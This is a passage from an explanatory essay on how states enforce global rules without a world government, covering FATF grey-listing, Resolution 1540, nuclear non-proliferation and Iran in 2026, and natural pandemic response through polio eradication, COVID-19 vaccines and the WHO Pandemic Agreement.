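Without an agreement, the fifth country chooses a level of 10, which is much worse for the group than no geoengineering. Weitzman would require three quarters of the votes to raise the level but only one quarter to lower it. Four of the five countries would vote to go from 1 to 2, but only three would vote to go from 2 to 3, so the level settles at 2, which is best for the group.

Weitzman's proof that the vote finds the best level requires all countries to weigh too much and too little cooling in the same way. The rule also needs enforcement against any country that wants more cooling, and Weitzman calls his own proposal naive. But the number of states to cover is limited, and other states would have some time to react. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree, and temperatures returned to normal within a year or two. A free driver would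 therefore have to keep spraying, whereas someone releasing a pathogen might need to act only once.

### Three ways to reduce the coverage needed

Based on the risk formula, there seem to be three ways to make a mutual-restraint good depend less on controlling everybody. The figures below start from 200 actors, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing the harm.

| Change | Yearly risk |
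|---|---|
| No change | 18% |
| Half as many actors are able to cause the harm | 9.5% |
| Each actor is half as likely to attempt it | 9.5% |
| Defences stop half of all attempts | 9.5% |
| All three changes together | 2.5% |

Reducing the number of actors who can cause harm often means controlling something they all need. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could supply synthetic DNA, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Limiting access to large amounts of computing power could work similarly for AI. The authority then has to cover a few suppliers instead of all their customers. This fails if the ingredients are available everywhere, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's example, or if the technology becomes easy enough to use without the supplier.

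Background checks, safer equipment and channels for reporting suspicious colleagues can lower the chance that each actor causes harm. These measures work best while few people have the necessary skills. Bostrom thinks closer screening of laboratory staff could make a meaningful difference in the first years after a dangerous biotechnology appears. Punishment deters people who want to stay free and alive, but not those prepared to die in an attack.

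Defences don't require anyone to identify the attacker or obtain every state's consent. A coalition, or sometimes a single country, can develop a vaccine or better air filters. Sotos counts defences as reducing the number of actors able to end civilisation, because they exclude anyone whose attack would fail.

He is also cautious about relying on them. Unless people are already vaccinated, someone has to detect an attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, perhaps make billions of doses, and distribute them before the disease takes hold. A different pathogen may need a different remedy, and against some weapons there may never be a good defence.

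Where defences work, they can replace much coercion. If they stop 90 percent of attempts by the 200 equal actors, the yearly risk falls to about 2 percent, the same as if an authority had perfectly restrained 180 of them.

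## How rules reach states that do not consent, without a world government

If one actor can harm everyone, a rule against the harm has to apply to nearly every state, including those that would rather not follow it. Bostrom argued that if technology became dangerous enough, enforcing such a rule would require global governance. Governments have tried to apply some security rules almost everywhere without a world government. They have had more success in changing national laws than in stopping a government that is determined to break the rules.

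### Terrorist financing and the banks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda between $300,000 and $500,000. Most of the hijackers' money moved through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. Fewer than ten countries then had laws against financing terrorism, according to the political scientist Julia Morse in a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. A 1999 United Nations treaty had called for such laws, and *Lexicon of Terror* (Zarate and Watson, 2022) counts 189 parties to it. Yet only about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, compared with more than 100 in 2015.

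Morse attributes much of this change to a list published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising the criminal origin of money. It has only 39 members, and its standards are not legally binding. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow the standards without having helped write them. Morse says they agreed partly because of early coercion.

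Officials visit each country and rate both its laws and how well they work. A country with too many failing ratings has some time to improve before FATF names it publicly. The grey list is for countries that have promised to fix their problems by a deadline. The black list is for more serious cases, and FATF can ask states to take countermeasures against the countries on it. Morse says FATF had only done this against North Korea and Iran. In February 2026 FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list, and in June it removed Algeria and Namibia, which had completed their plans.

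Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) doesn't call on banks to make extra checks on the countries it names. But national regulators require banks to look harder at risky customers, and fined them close to $2 billion in 2021 for failures of this kind. The rules don't say exactly who is risky, and a public list of countries is easy to put into a risk model. Payments to a listed country may then become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks may stop doing business there. The country's own banks, which rarely lobby for stricter regulation, end up pressing their government for it.

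### Did listing change the laws?

Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, and none of those it later listed did. She estimates that after 60 months almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted countries, and that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, took longer than many listed countries.

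FATF didn't choose these countries at random, so pressure from banks may not explain all of the difference. Listed countries had the worst laws and the most to fix, and each received a plan, a deadline and a lot of attention. But Morse found that countries where cross-border banking was especially important complied fastest, as one would expect if pressure from banks mattered.

It is less clear how much listing costs a state. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Bank lending fell by an estimated 14 percent or so, but that estimate covered only ten of the 47 listed countries because of missing data. With all 47 included, the estimated fall is under 3 percent and could easily be due to chance.

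Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used more frequent data and looked for sudden changes when countries were listed. They found that grey-listing reduced inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, and that only 40 to 70 percent of the effect disappeared after a country left the list. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed and sensitive to which countries researchers include. A government may pass a law because it fears the cost of listing, even if it overestimates that cost.

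A new law doesn't guarantee that anyone obeys it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with FATF's directive to criminalise money laundering. But in field experiments banks often failed to screen customers properly, and those in wealthy countries were surprisingly among the worst. Morse finds fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after countries adopt strong laws, but warns that governments worried about terrorism may also be taking other measures.

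FATF is at roughly level 3 of the authority scale, with near-universal standards, verification and something close to sanctions. It rose from level 2 because a small coalition whose members host most of the world's important banks could pressure everyone else.

### Resolution 1540: binding on all, weakly monitored

The UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so a council of 15 states can bind all 193. The council used this power in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of and trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors. Every state must also control the relevant materials, whether or not it has signed any treaty on them.

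Some governments complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature and that such rules belonged in a treaty. NTI, a research group that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the resolution more widely accepted now.

Monitoring depends mostly on states' own reports. A Council committee reviews these reports and helps match states that need assistance with those that offer it. The committee has no inspectors who can demand entry and publishes nothing like FATF's grey list. A state that ignores the resolution faces no automatic penalty. The Council could punish it through a separate decision, but any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) could veto that.

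The committee's 2016 review found that states had taken more measures since 2011 but many still had gaps in how they secured dangerous materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*. The pandemic then delayed the next review. Part of the difficulty is the work involved, which the Stimson Center calls demanding because it ranges from comprehensive legislation to detecting illicit trade at the border. A poor state may want to comply but lack trained officials, like the islander who had no stone for his dike. The United Nations (2016) reported that the Council had called for more help for such states.

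Resolution 1540 is legally close to level 4, because a state can't opt out of it, but in practice it works mostly on level 1, with some level 2 assistance. FATF's standards, by contrast, have no legal force, but states that don't meet them run a real risk of losing business. The standards now also cover the financing of weapons proliferation, so banks can help enforce the Council's restrictions on it.

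### The nuclear non-proliferation treaty

Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors. The main rule for states is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. These five also hold the vetoes in the Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate on disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did.

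The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for breaches, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material. Inspectors measure it, attach seals and cameras, and check that none is missing. These safeguards work well for material that a state has declared, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA has since offered an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can decline it. If the IAEA's board finds that a state isn't complying, it reports the state to the Security Council.

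Supplier controls also reach countries that never joined the treaty. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and restricts sales of nuclear equipment and material to countries without adequate safeguards, whether or not those countries agree. These controls slow a weapons programme but may not stop it, since Pakistan got much of what it needed through Khan's network of private firms. In 2008 the group also exempted India from one of its main rules, at the urging of the United States.

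North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations. The treaty allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017, despite repeated sanctions. China, its main trading partner, has been reluctant to apply enough economic pressure to risk its collapse. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

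Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty isn't the only reason there are so few, because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on American protection instead. The treaty belongs on level 3, since a state can still stay out or withdraw.

### Iran in late 2026

As of late November 2026 Iran is still a member of the treaty, but inspectors can't tell whether it is complying. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. That is enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. More strikes hit nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

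Since the first bombing, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says the agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use. The agency doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether the plant contains any nuclear material.

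Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed (Daily Excelsior, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Days later, a deputy foreign minister said inspectors would get no access until the war had permanently ended, and suspected them of wanting to assess how well American weapons had worked (Khaleej Times, *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites*, 2026). US Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the decision to attack and said economic pressure now made further military action unnecessary (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

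Iran may yet follow North Korea out of the NPT. Its members of parliament debated leaving in November, according to the headline of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Lawmakers have already registered withdrawal bills, and a senior lawmaker said parliament would move quickly once the state decided to leave, as reported in TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

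The strikes were level 4 enforcement without a world government. They heavily damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but inspectors also lost track of the uranium. Whether other countries are safer depends largely on how much of the uranium Iran can still recover, which inspectors cannot check.

### Who pays for enforcement?

Enforcement is itself a public good. Whoever punishes a holdout takes a loss, while every country that wanted the rule benefits. Suppose one of ten countries builds a forbidden weapon that is worth 6 to it, and stopping it is worth 2 to each of the other nine. Each of the nine can impose sanctions that make the holdout lose 1 and the country imposing them lose 0.5. The holdout gives up the weapon if it loses more than 6.

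| Countries imposing sanctions | Holdout's loss | Loss if 30 percent of the trade leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.3 |

If no other trade replaces what the sanctions cut off, seven of the nine countries are enough, so two can keep trading with the holdout and still benefit. If smugglers and other suppliers replace 30 percent of the lost trade, all nine have to take part, and a single refusal lets the holdout withstand the sanctions. Sanctions are mostly an aggregate-effort good, but when the target is this hard to pressure, they are almost as fragile as a weakest-link good. A country that depends on the holdout's trade, or values it as an ally, may well refuse to take part.

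A military strike is closer to a best-shot good. If destroying the weapon is worth 2 to each of the nine countries, a strong country that can do it at a cost of 1.5 gains 0.5 by acting alone. If the strike costs it 2.5, it won't act, although the nine together would gain 18 from success. Military enforcement therefore tends to depend on a hegemon, a state so much stronger than the others that it can act for them. Financial sanctions depend on one too, because most large banks need access to US dollars and so have to take American rules seriously.

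But a hegemon weighs the harm and benefit to itself before punishing a breach, so it may spare a useful ally and punish another state for the same act. This fits the nuclear record fairly well. The United States has put far less pressure on Israel, an ally widely believed to have nuclear weapons, than on Iran, and it sought an exemption for India, which it wanted as a partner. Attacking North Korea would be extremely dangerous, because North Korea can retaliate with nuclear weapons and has artillery within range of Seoul. Four cases explained afterwards are weak evidence, but other governments may still conclude from them that it is safest to be an American ally or to finish a bomb quickly.

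### Vetoes, exemptions and burdens on weak states

The veto protects permanent members and their friends from the Security Council's strongest powers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way round it. If a party complained of a serious breach, earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and the procedure can't make unwilling trading partners apply the sanctions.

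The countries that enforce the rules are often exempt from them or slow to follow them. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but requires every other member to forgo them. Morse mentions that leaks such as the Pandora Papers exposed money hidden in the United States under its trust and property laws. The US financial system is so large that even a small criminal share of its transactions is a lot of money, but FATF's grey list has mostly held smaller and poorer countries.

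Those countries also suffer much of the harm. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell mainly in emerging and developing economies. Morse reports that some Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now have one each, though she says other banking regulations contributed. Nauru and, for a while, Vanuatu lost their banking links altogether. People in fragile states who receive money from relatives abroad can suffer for the failings of a government they have little power to change.

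Market pressure is also hard for governments to end. After they eased earlier sanctions on Iran, many companies still avoided doing business there. If compliance brings only partial relief, a holdout state has less reason to comply.

### What control of a chokepoint can achieve

A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can control its users. Examples include international banking and specialised nuclear equipment. A coalition that holds a chokepoint can make an outsider choose between accepting a rule and losing the input, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures did. The coalition does not need the outsider's vote or control of the outsider's territory, so a level 2 coalition can achieve coverage that would otherwise require a near-universal treaty.

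This works best when outsiders need the input badly, can't get it elsewhere, and can easily prove that they have complied. FATF can easily check whether a country has passed a law, so governments pass laws, but it is much harder to check whether thousands of banks apply them every day. FATF now tries to measure how effective the laws are, but Morse says there is no full agreement on what "effective" means. Alternatives to the chokepoint can also appear. For example, cryptocurrencies let people move money without a bank, and many countries hardly regulate them.

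Chokepoints work least well against a government that will accept almost any loss or already has what it needs. Cutting off nuclear suppliers does not remove uranium that a country has already enriched. The coalition's own members can also escape, because they rarely face the pressure they apply to outsiders. These gaps might be tolerable for an aggregate-effort good, but for a mutual-restraint good they may leave unrestrained the actors who pose most of the risk.

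## Natural pandemics: eradication, surveillance, containment and vaccines

Nobody starts a natural pandemic on purpose, so defending against one depends less on restraining hostile governments than on getting nearly 200 governments to do several jobs. They have to eradicate diseases where possible, detect new outbreaks early, slow their spread, and develop and distribute vaccines. A country that refuses to help does far more damage to some of these efforts than to others.

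### The vaccination threshold

To eradicate a disease, health workers have to break its chain of transmission in every country. How many people must be immune depends on the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Suppose R₀ is 6. If half the population is immune, each case leads to three others. If five in six are immune, it leads to only one, and the number of cases stops growing. More generally, if a share v of the population is immune, each case leads to R₀ × (1 − v) others. Setting this equal to one gives the threshold, as *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication* explains:

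v = 1 − 1/R₀

The disease dies out when the immune share of the population is above the threshold. The threshold is 67 percent if R₀ is 3, 83 percent if it is 6, and 93 percent if it is 15, which is roughly the R₀ of measles. Few vaccines work in everybody. If R₀ is 6 and a vaccine works in 90 percent of people, health workers must vaccinate 93 percent of the population to make 83 percent immune.

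The weakest link in eradication can be a group much smaller than a country, because a country can pass the immunity threshold on average and still have the disease. Suppose 30 percent of people in an isolated tenth of the population are immune, compared with 90 percent of everyone else. The average is 84 percent, but if members of the isolated group mostly meet one another, each case among them leads to 4.2 others. *Lessons From the Polio Endgame* (Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens, 2017) blames the delays in eradicating polio on failure to reach such groups.

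While even one such reservoir remains, every country has to keep paying for vaccination, because travellers can carry the virus out and every newborn child is susceptible. Suppose ten countries each spend 10 a year on vaccination, and only one still has the disease. The other nine together spend 90 a year to keep it out. At an interest rate of 3 percent, spending 90 a year for ever is equivalent to spending 3,000 now, so the nine would gain from paying almost any realistic sum to help the tenth eliminate the disease.

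### Eradicating a disease or controlling it

Eradication is an investment, because vaccination can stop once it succeeds. Barrett and Hoel (2007), in *Optimal disease eradication*, find that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either to eradicate or to vaccinate at a low rate, and never to keep vaccination at a high rate indefinitely. Suppose eradication requires vaccinating 83 percent of the world's population, and each percent costs 1 a year to keep vaccinated. At a 3 percent discount rate, staying at 80 percent forever is equivalent to spending 2,667 now. Reaching 84 percent for ten years and then stopping is equivalent to spending about 717, or 1,024 if the last four points cost ten times as much. But the saving depends on the campaign succeeding within those ten years.

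Control also gives countries worse incentives than eradication does. When one country controls a disease better, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to control it themselves. With eradication, a country may have more reason to eliminate the disease at home once the others have done so. *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) distinguishes four situations.

| World gains from eradication? | Would a country gain by eliminating the disease alone? | Would the last country gain by eliminating it? | Result without an agreement |
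|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Control |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Eradication |
| Yes | No | Yes | Either, depending on trust |
| Yes | No | No | Control, although eradication would be better |

In the third situation, countries need only assurance, which is level 1 on the authority scale. The fourth is a prisoner's dilemma, and Barrett thinks it requires outside enforcement. His earlier *Global Disease Eradication* concludes that eradication will generally need strong international institutions. By 2004 he was more hopeful, because rich countries often gain enough to pay for elimination in poor ones. So if cost is the only reason the last country is unwilling to eliminate the disease, a level 2 coalition can turn the fourth situation into the third by paying.

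### Smallpox

Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against it. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease but were still vaccinating. Barrett estimates that eradication cost about $100 million in international funding and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, a return of roughly 450 to one. The United States saved about $150 million a year, worth $5 billion in total, so it would have gained even if it had paid all of the international funding itself.

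Even so, the campaign was always short of money. The United States gave more than any other country, but other donors, especially Sweden, had to make up the shortfall. Barrett suggests that donors hoped others would pay, and that no group within a country gained enough to lobby hard for the campaign. Rich countries covered only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries, which paid the rest.

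The last countries with smallpox generally wanted to be rid of it. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, for an extra cost of only about $17 million. But its earlier attempts to eliminate the disease had failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skills. WHO sent epidemiologists, and donors supplied vaccine that survived the heat. Indian health workers went from house to house looking for cases, then vaccinated the people around each one, which stopped outbreaks without vaccinating the whole country. India had its last case in 1975, and the last natural case anywhere was in Somalia in 1977.

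The historian Paul Greenough has documented that some vaccinators in India and Bangladesh used force on people who refused vaccination. They used this level 4 authority within each country with its government's support, and no outside power had to force either government to take part.

### Polio in late 2026

Governments set out to eradicate polio in 1988, when it paralysed about 350,000 people a year. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are now extinct, and the third remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. All but the last of the yearly case counts below come from *Polio Global update* (2026).

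| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 176 | 140 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 99 | 52 | At least 53 |

Afghanistan had 42 polio cases in 2026 by early November (VOA, *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge*, 2026), up from 21 in 2025. Pakistan had 11 by 1 December (IANS, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa*, 2026), down from 31 in 2025. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) mentions a target of stopping endemic transmission of wild poliovirus in 2026, which the world is almost certain to miss.

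The Taliban suspended house-to-house vaccination in autumn 2024, so parents have had to take their children to mosques or other sites. A shortage of female vaccinators makes it harder to reach some families. Afghan officials instead blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Both explanations may be right, because a campaign without home visits is especially likely to miss newly arrived children.

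In Pakistan more than 200,000 health workers go from door to door, but gunmen attack them. In the first four days of November, IANS reported, attackers killed two police officers on their way to guard a vaccination team and kidnapped five polio workers in two incidents. Arab News' *Pakistan reports ninth polio case of 2026 as vaccination drive continues* (2026) also mentions misinformation and vaccine refusals. In 2011 the CIA made matters worse by running a sham hepatitis vaccination programme there while searching for Osama bin Laden.

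More coercion from abroad would probably not help. The United States and its allies kept troops in Afghanistan for 20 years without eliminating polio there. Persuasion by people families already trust has a better record. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a household head in northern Nigeria who thought the vaccine might be a foreign plot to reduce the population. A respected Islamic leader from a nearby community spent several days talking to him, and the family was eventually willing to accept the vaccine.

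The campaign is also short of money. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs it, cut its 2026 budget by 30 percent and was still $1.7 billion short for its 2022–2029 strategy (GPEI, 2025). Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) attributes the gap largely to aid cuts by the United States and other rich countries. Britain has since decided to end its direct funding. In *World Polio Day*, Levin (2026) warns that this could weaken the campaign while vaccination rates are falling and more sewage samples contain the virus.

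Barrett's 2004 estimates suggest that this saving is shortsighted. If the United States could stop vaccinating against polio, it would save about $230 million a year, worth about $7.6 billion in total. Ignoring inflation and delay, it would gain from filling the entire $1.7 billion funding gap if that raised the chance of eradication by about 22 percentage points. But the $7.6 billion estimate is probably too high, because countries plan to keep using the injected vaccine for years after the wild virus is gone.

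To eradicate polio, all countries must also coordinate to stop using the oral vaccine after the last wild case. The vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread among unvaccinated children and regain the ability to paralyse. If one country went on using it, others might feel they had to keep vaccinating too.

### Seeing an outbreak where it starts

Surveillance is a weaker-link good. The country where an outbreak starts has the best chance of noticing it early, but others can notice it later by testing travellers or sewage. If cases double every four days, there will be 32 times as many by the time another country finds the outbreak 20 days later. Strong surveillance elsewhere therefore limits the damage from weak surveillance in one country, but doesn't make up for all the lost time.

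A government may also know about an outbreak and hide it. Suppose prompt reporting stops an outbreak but costs the country 5 in lost trade and tourism. If the government keeps quiet, the outbreak has an 80 percent chance of fading away unnoticed and a 20 percent chance of spreading, which would cost the country 15 and the rest of the world 200. Silence costs the country 3 on average, less than reporting does, so the government keeps quiet, and the rest of the world loses 40 on average. Compensation of a little over 2 for reporting would change its decision. So would a penalty of a little over 10 for concealment, if the truth always came out when the disease spread and others could be relied on to impose the penalty.

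The main rules on reporting are the International Health Regulations, which WHO's members revised in 2005 after SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002–2003. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 to notify WHO if it might become an international emergency. WHO can also act on unofficial reports, including press reports, and ask the government to confirm them. WHO's director-general can declare an emergency and recommend measures, as Margaret Chan did for polio in May 2014. That emergency is still in force, and GPEI's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the current director-general extended the recommendations after a committee meeting in May 2026.

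The regulations require governments to report, but don't punish those that fail to or compensate those that do. WHO can criticise a government publicly, which Barrett describes as its approach to polio. During the SARS outbreak it went further and issued travel alerts. Such alerts put pressure on a government that hides an outbreak, but fear of an alert also gives governments a reason to hide outbreaks.

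### What COVID-19 showed about reporting

WHO learned of the first known COVID-19 cases on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website. It asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for replying. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. A Shanghai laboratory published the virus's genome on 11 January without permission, and the authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

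The delay probably mattered a great deal. Shengjie Lai and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2020, used a model to estimate that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier, though officials may not have known enough to act that early. Many other governments also wasted time, doing little until March even though WHO had declared an emergency on 30 January.

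Countries also suffered for reporting honestly. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the omicron variant and shared what they knew within days. Dozens of countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa, though the variant was already spreading elsewhere. A government that saw this could reasonably have concluded that it should sequence fewer samples.

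Poor countries need money and laboratories for surveillance, and providing them takes a level 2 coalition. Such a coalition could also run a fund to compensate countries that report outbreaks early. Dealing with countries that conceal outbreaks takes something closer to level 3, such as a right for WHO to send investigators at short notice. An independent panel recommended such a right in 2021, but states have not agreed to it.

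### Slowing the spread

Reducing transmission is largely an aggregate-effort good. Preventing an infection in any country means fewer infected travellers and fewer chances for a dangerous variant to evolve. If R₀ is 3 and a country halves people's contacts, each case still causes 1.5 new ones on average, but the disease spreads more slowly and other countries gain time.

Countries are less tempted to free ride on epidemic control than on climate action, because most of the benefit stays at home. A government that slows an epidemic keeps its own hospitals working. It can also protect itself from failures elsewhere. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and recorded fewer deaths than expected that year while the virus spread through most of the world. Not every country can do this, and a closed border separates families and damages tourism, but it means that one country's failure to control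 the virus need not undo the efforts of all the others.

The exception is a new disease that the world could still stamp out. Health workers ended the SARS outbreak in July 2003, after about 8,000 cases, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Every affected country had to succeed, so this was a weakest-link good. Barrett thinks acting quickly makes economic sense because eradicating a disease is cheaper before it becomes established. Once COVID-19 had spread around the world, stopping it everywhere was no longer realistic, and controlling it was better described as depending on the sum of countries' efforts.

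### Inventing a vaccine and sharing the doses

The COVID-19 vaccines are an example of a best-shot good with several competitors. Moderna gave a volunteer its first dose on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after the Shanghai laboratory published the genome. Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop.

The United States alone spent more than $10 billion on vaccines in 2020, backing several designs at once and paying for factories before anyone knew which design would work. No central authority had to choose the winner, and duplicating effort was sensible because some attempts failed. Merck abandoned two vaccines in January 2021, and CureVac's was only about 47 percent effective in its main trial.

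One successful inventor can provide the knowledge for everyone, but each vaccine dose can go to only one person. Suppose two countries have a million people each, and everyone will catch a disease unless vaccinated. In each country, it would kill 5 percent of the 200,000 oldest people and 0.1 percent of the rest. A million doses save 10,800 lives if they all go to one country, but 20,600 if both countries vaccinate their oldest people first. Sharing saves far more lives in total, but a government that controls the supply can vaccinate its own young people before older people in the other country.

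COVAX was an attempt to prevent this. WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set it up in 2020 so that rich and poor countries could buy a range of vaccines together, with donors paying for the doses of 92 poorer economies. But rich countries could also sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and they did. Canada reserved enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. COVAX relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most exports in spring 2021, during a severe wave of its own.

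COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in rich countries. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. They also estimated that nearly 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021, as WHO had targeted.

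COVAX's record had improved by the time it closed at the end of 2023. It had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies, and 57 percent of people in the 92 poorer ones had received two doses of some vaccine, compared with 67 percent worldwide. But many of its doses arrived after the deadliest waves. COVAX was a level 2 coalition whose richest members could get vaccines sooner by buying them outside it, so they had little reason to wait their turn.

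### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to improve the response to the next pandemic. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland, Iran and Israel. The United States took no part in the final talks and left WHO in January 2026. Argentina also announced that it would leave.

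States that join will have to plan for pandemics, strengthen surveillance, and work to prevent diseases from passing from animals to people. They also commit to promoting technology transfer on mutually agreed terms and to attaching conditions on access to publicly funded research. Many of these duties depend on a country's means and laws. Under the text, WHO gains no power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans.

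Its most concrete part is a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits from using them. Countries would quickly provide samples and genetic sequences. In return, during a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. The system would reward countries for reporting early and reserve some doses before rich countries could buy them all.

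States have not yet agreed on the annex that sets out how the system will work. They missed a deadline in May 2026 and, after another round of talks in November, committed to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so it is not yet binding.

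One of the main disputes is over who may use the sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want anonymous access, which would leave developing countries with no guarantee of receiving vaccines made from the data they share. Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that even basic definitions, including which pathogens the system should cover, were unsettled after the September talks.

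The theory of public goods supports the developing countries on this point. If nine manufacturers give up 20% of their output and another downloads the same sequences anonymously, that one can sell everything it makes, which gives the others less reason to take part. Registering users seems a small burden if it prevents this, though it must not delay research in an emergency. Countries can also withhold their samples. Indonesia did so with bird flu in 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford.

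| Protection | Type of good | Authority that seems sufficient between states | What the agreement would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication | Weakest link | Level 1 or 2 | Little |
| Surveillance | Weaker link, with a reason to hide outbreaks | Level 2 for capacity, level 3 against concealment | Help and some reward for sharing, but no inspections |
| Slowing the spread | Mostly aggregate effort | Level 1 or 2 | Plans and advice |
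| Inventing vaccines | Best shot | Level 0 to 2 | Support for research and access to its results |
| Supplying doses | Rival | Level 2, or level 3 if producers block exports | A reserved share, if manufacturers sign up |

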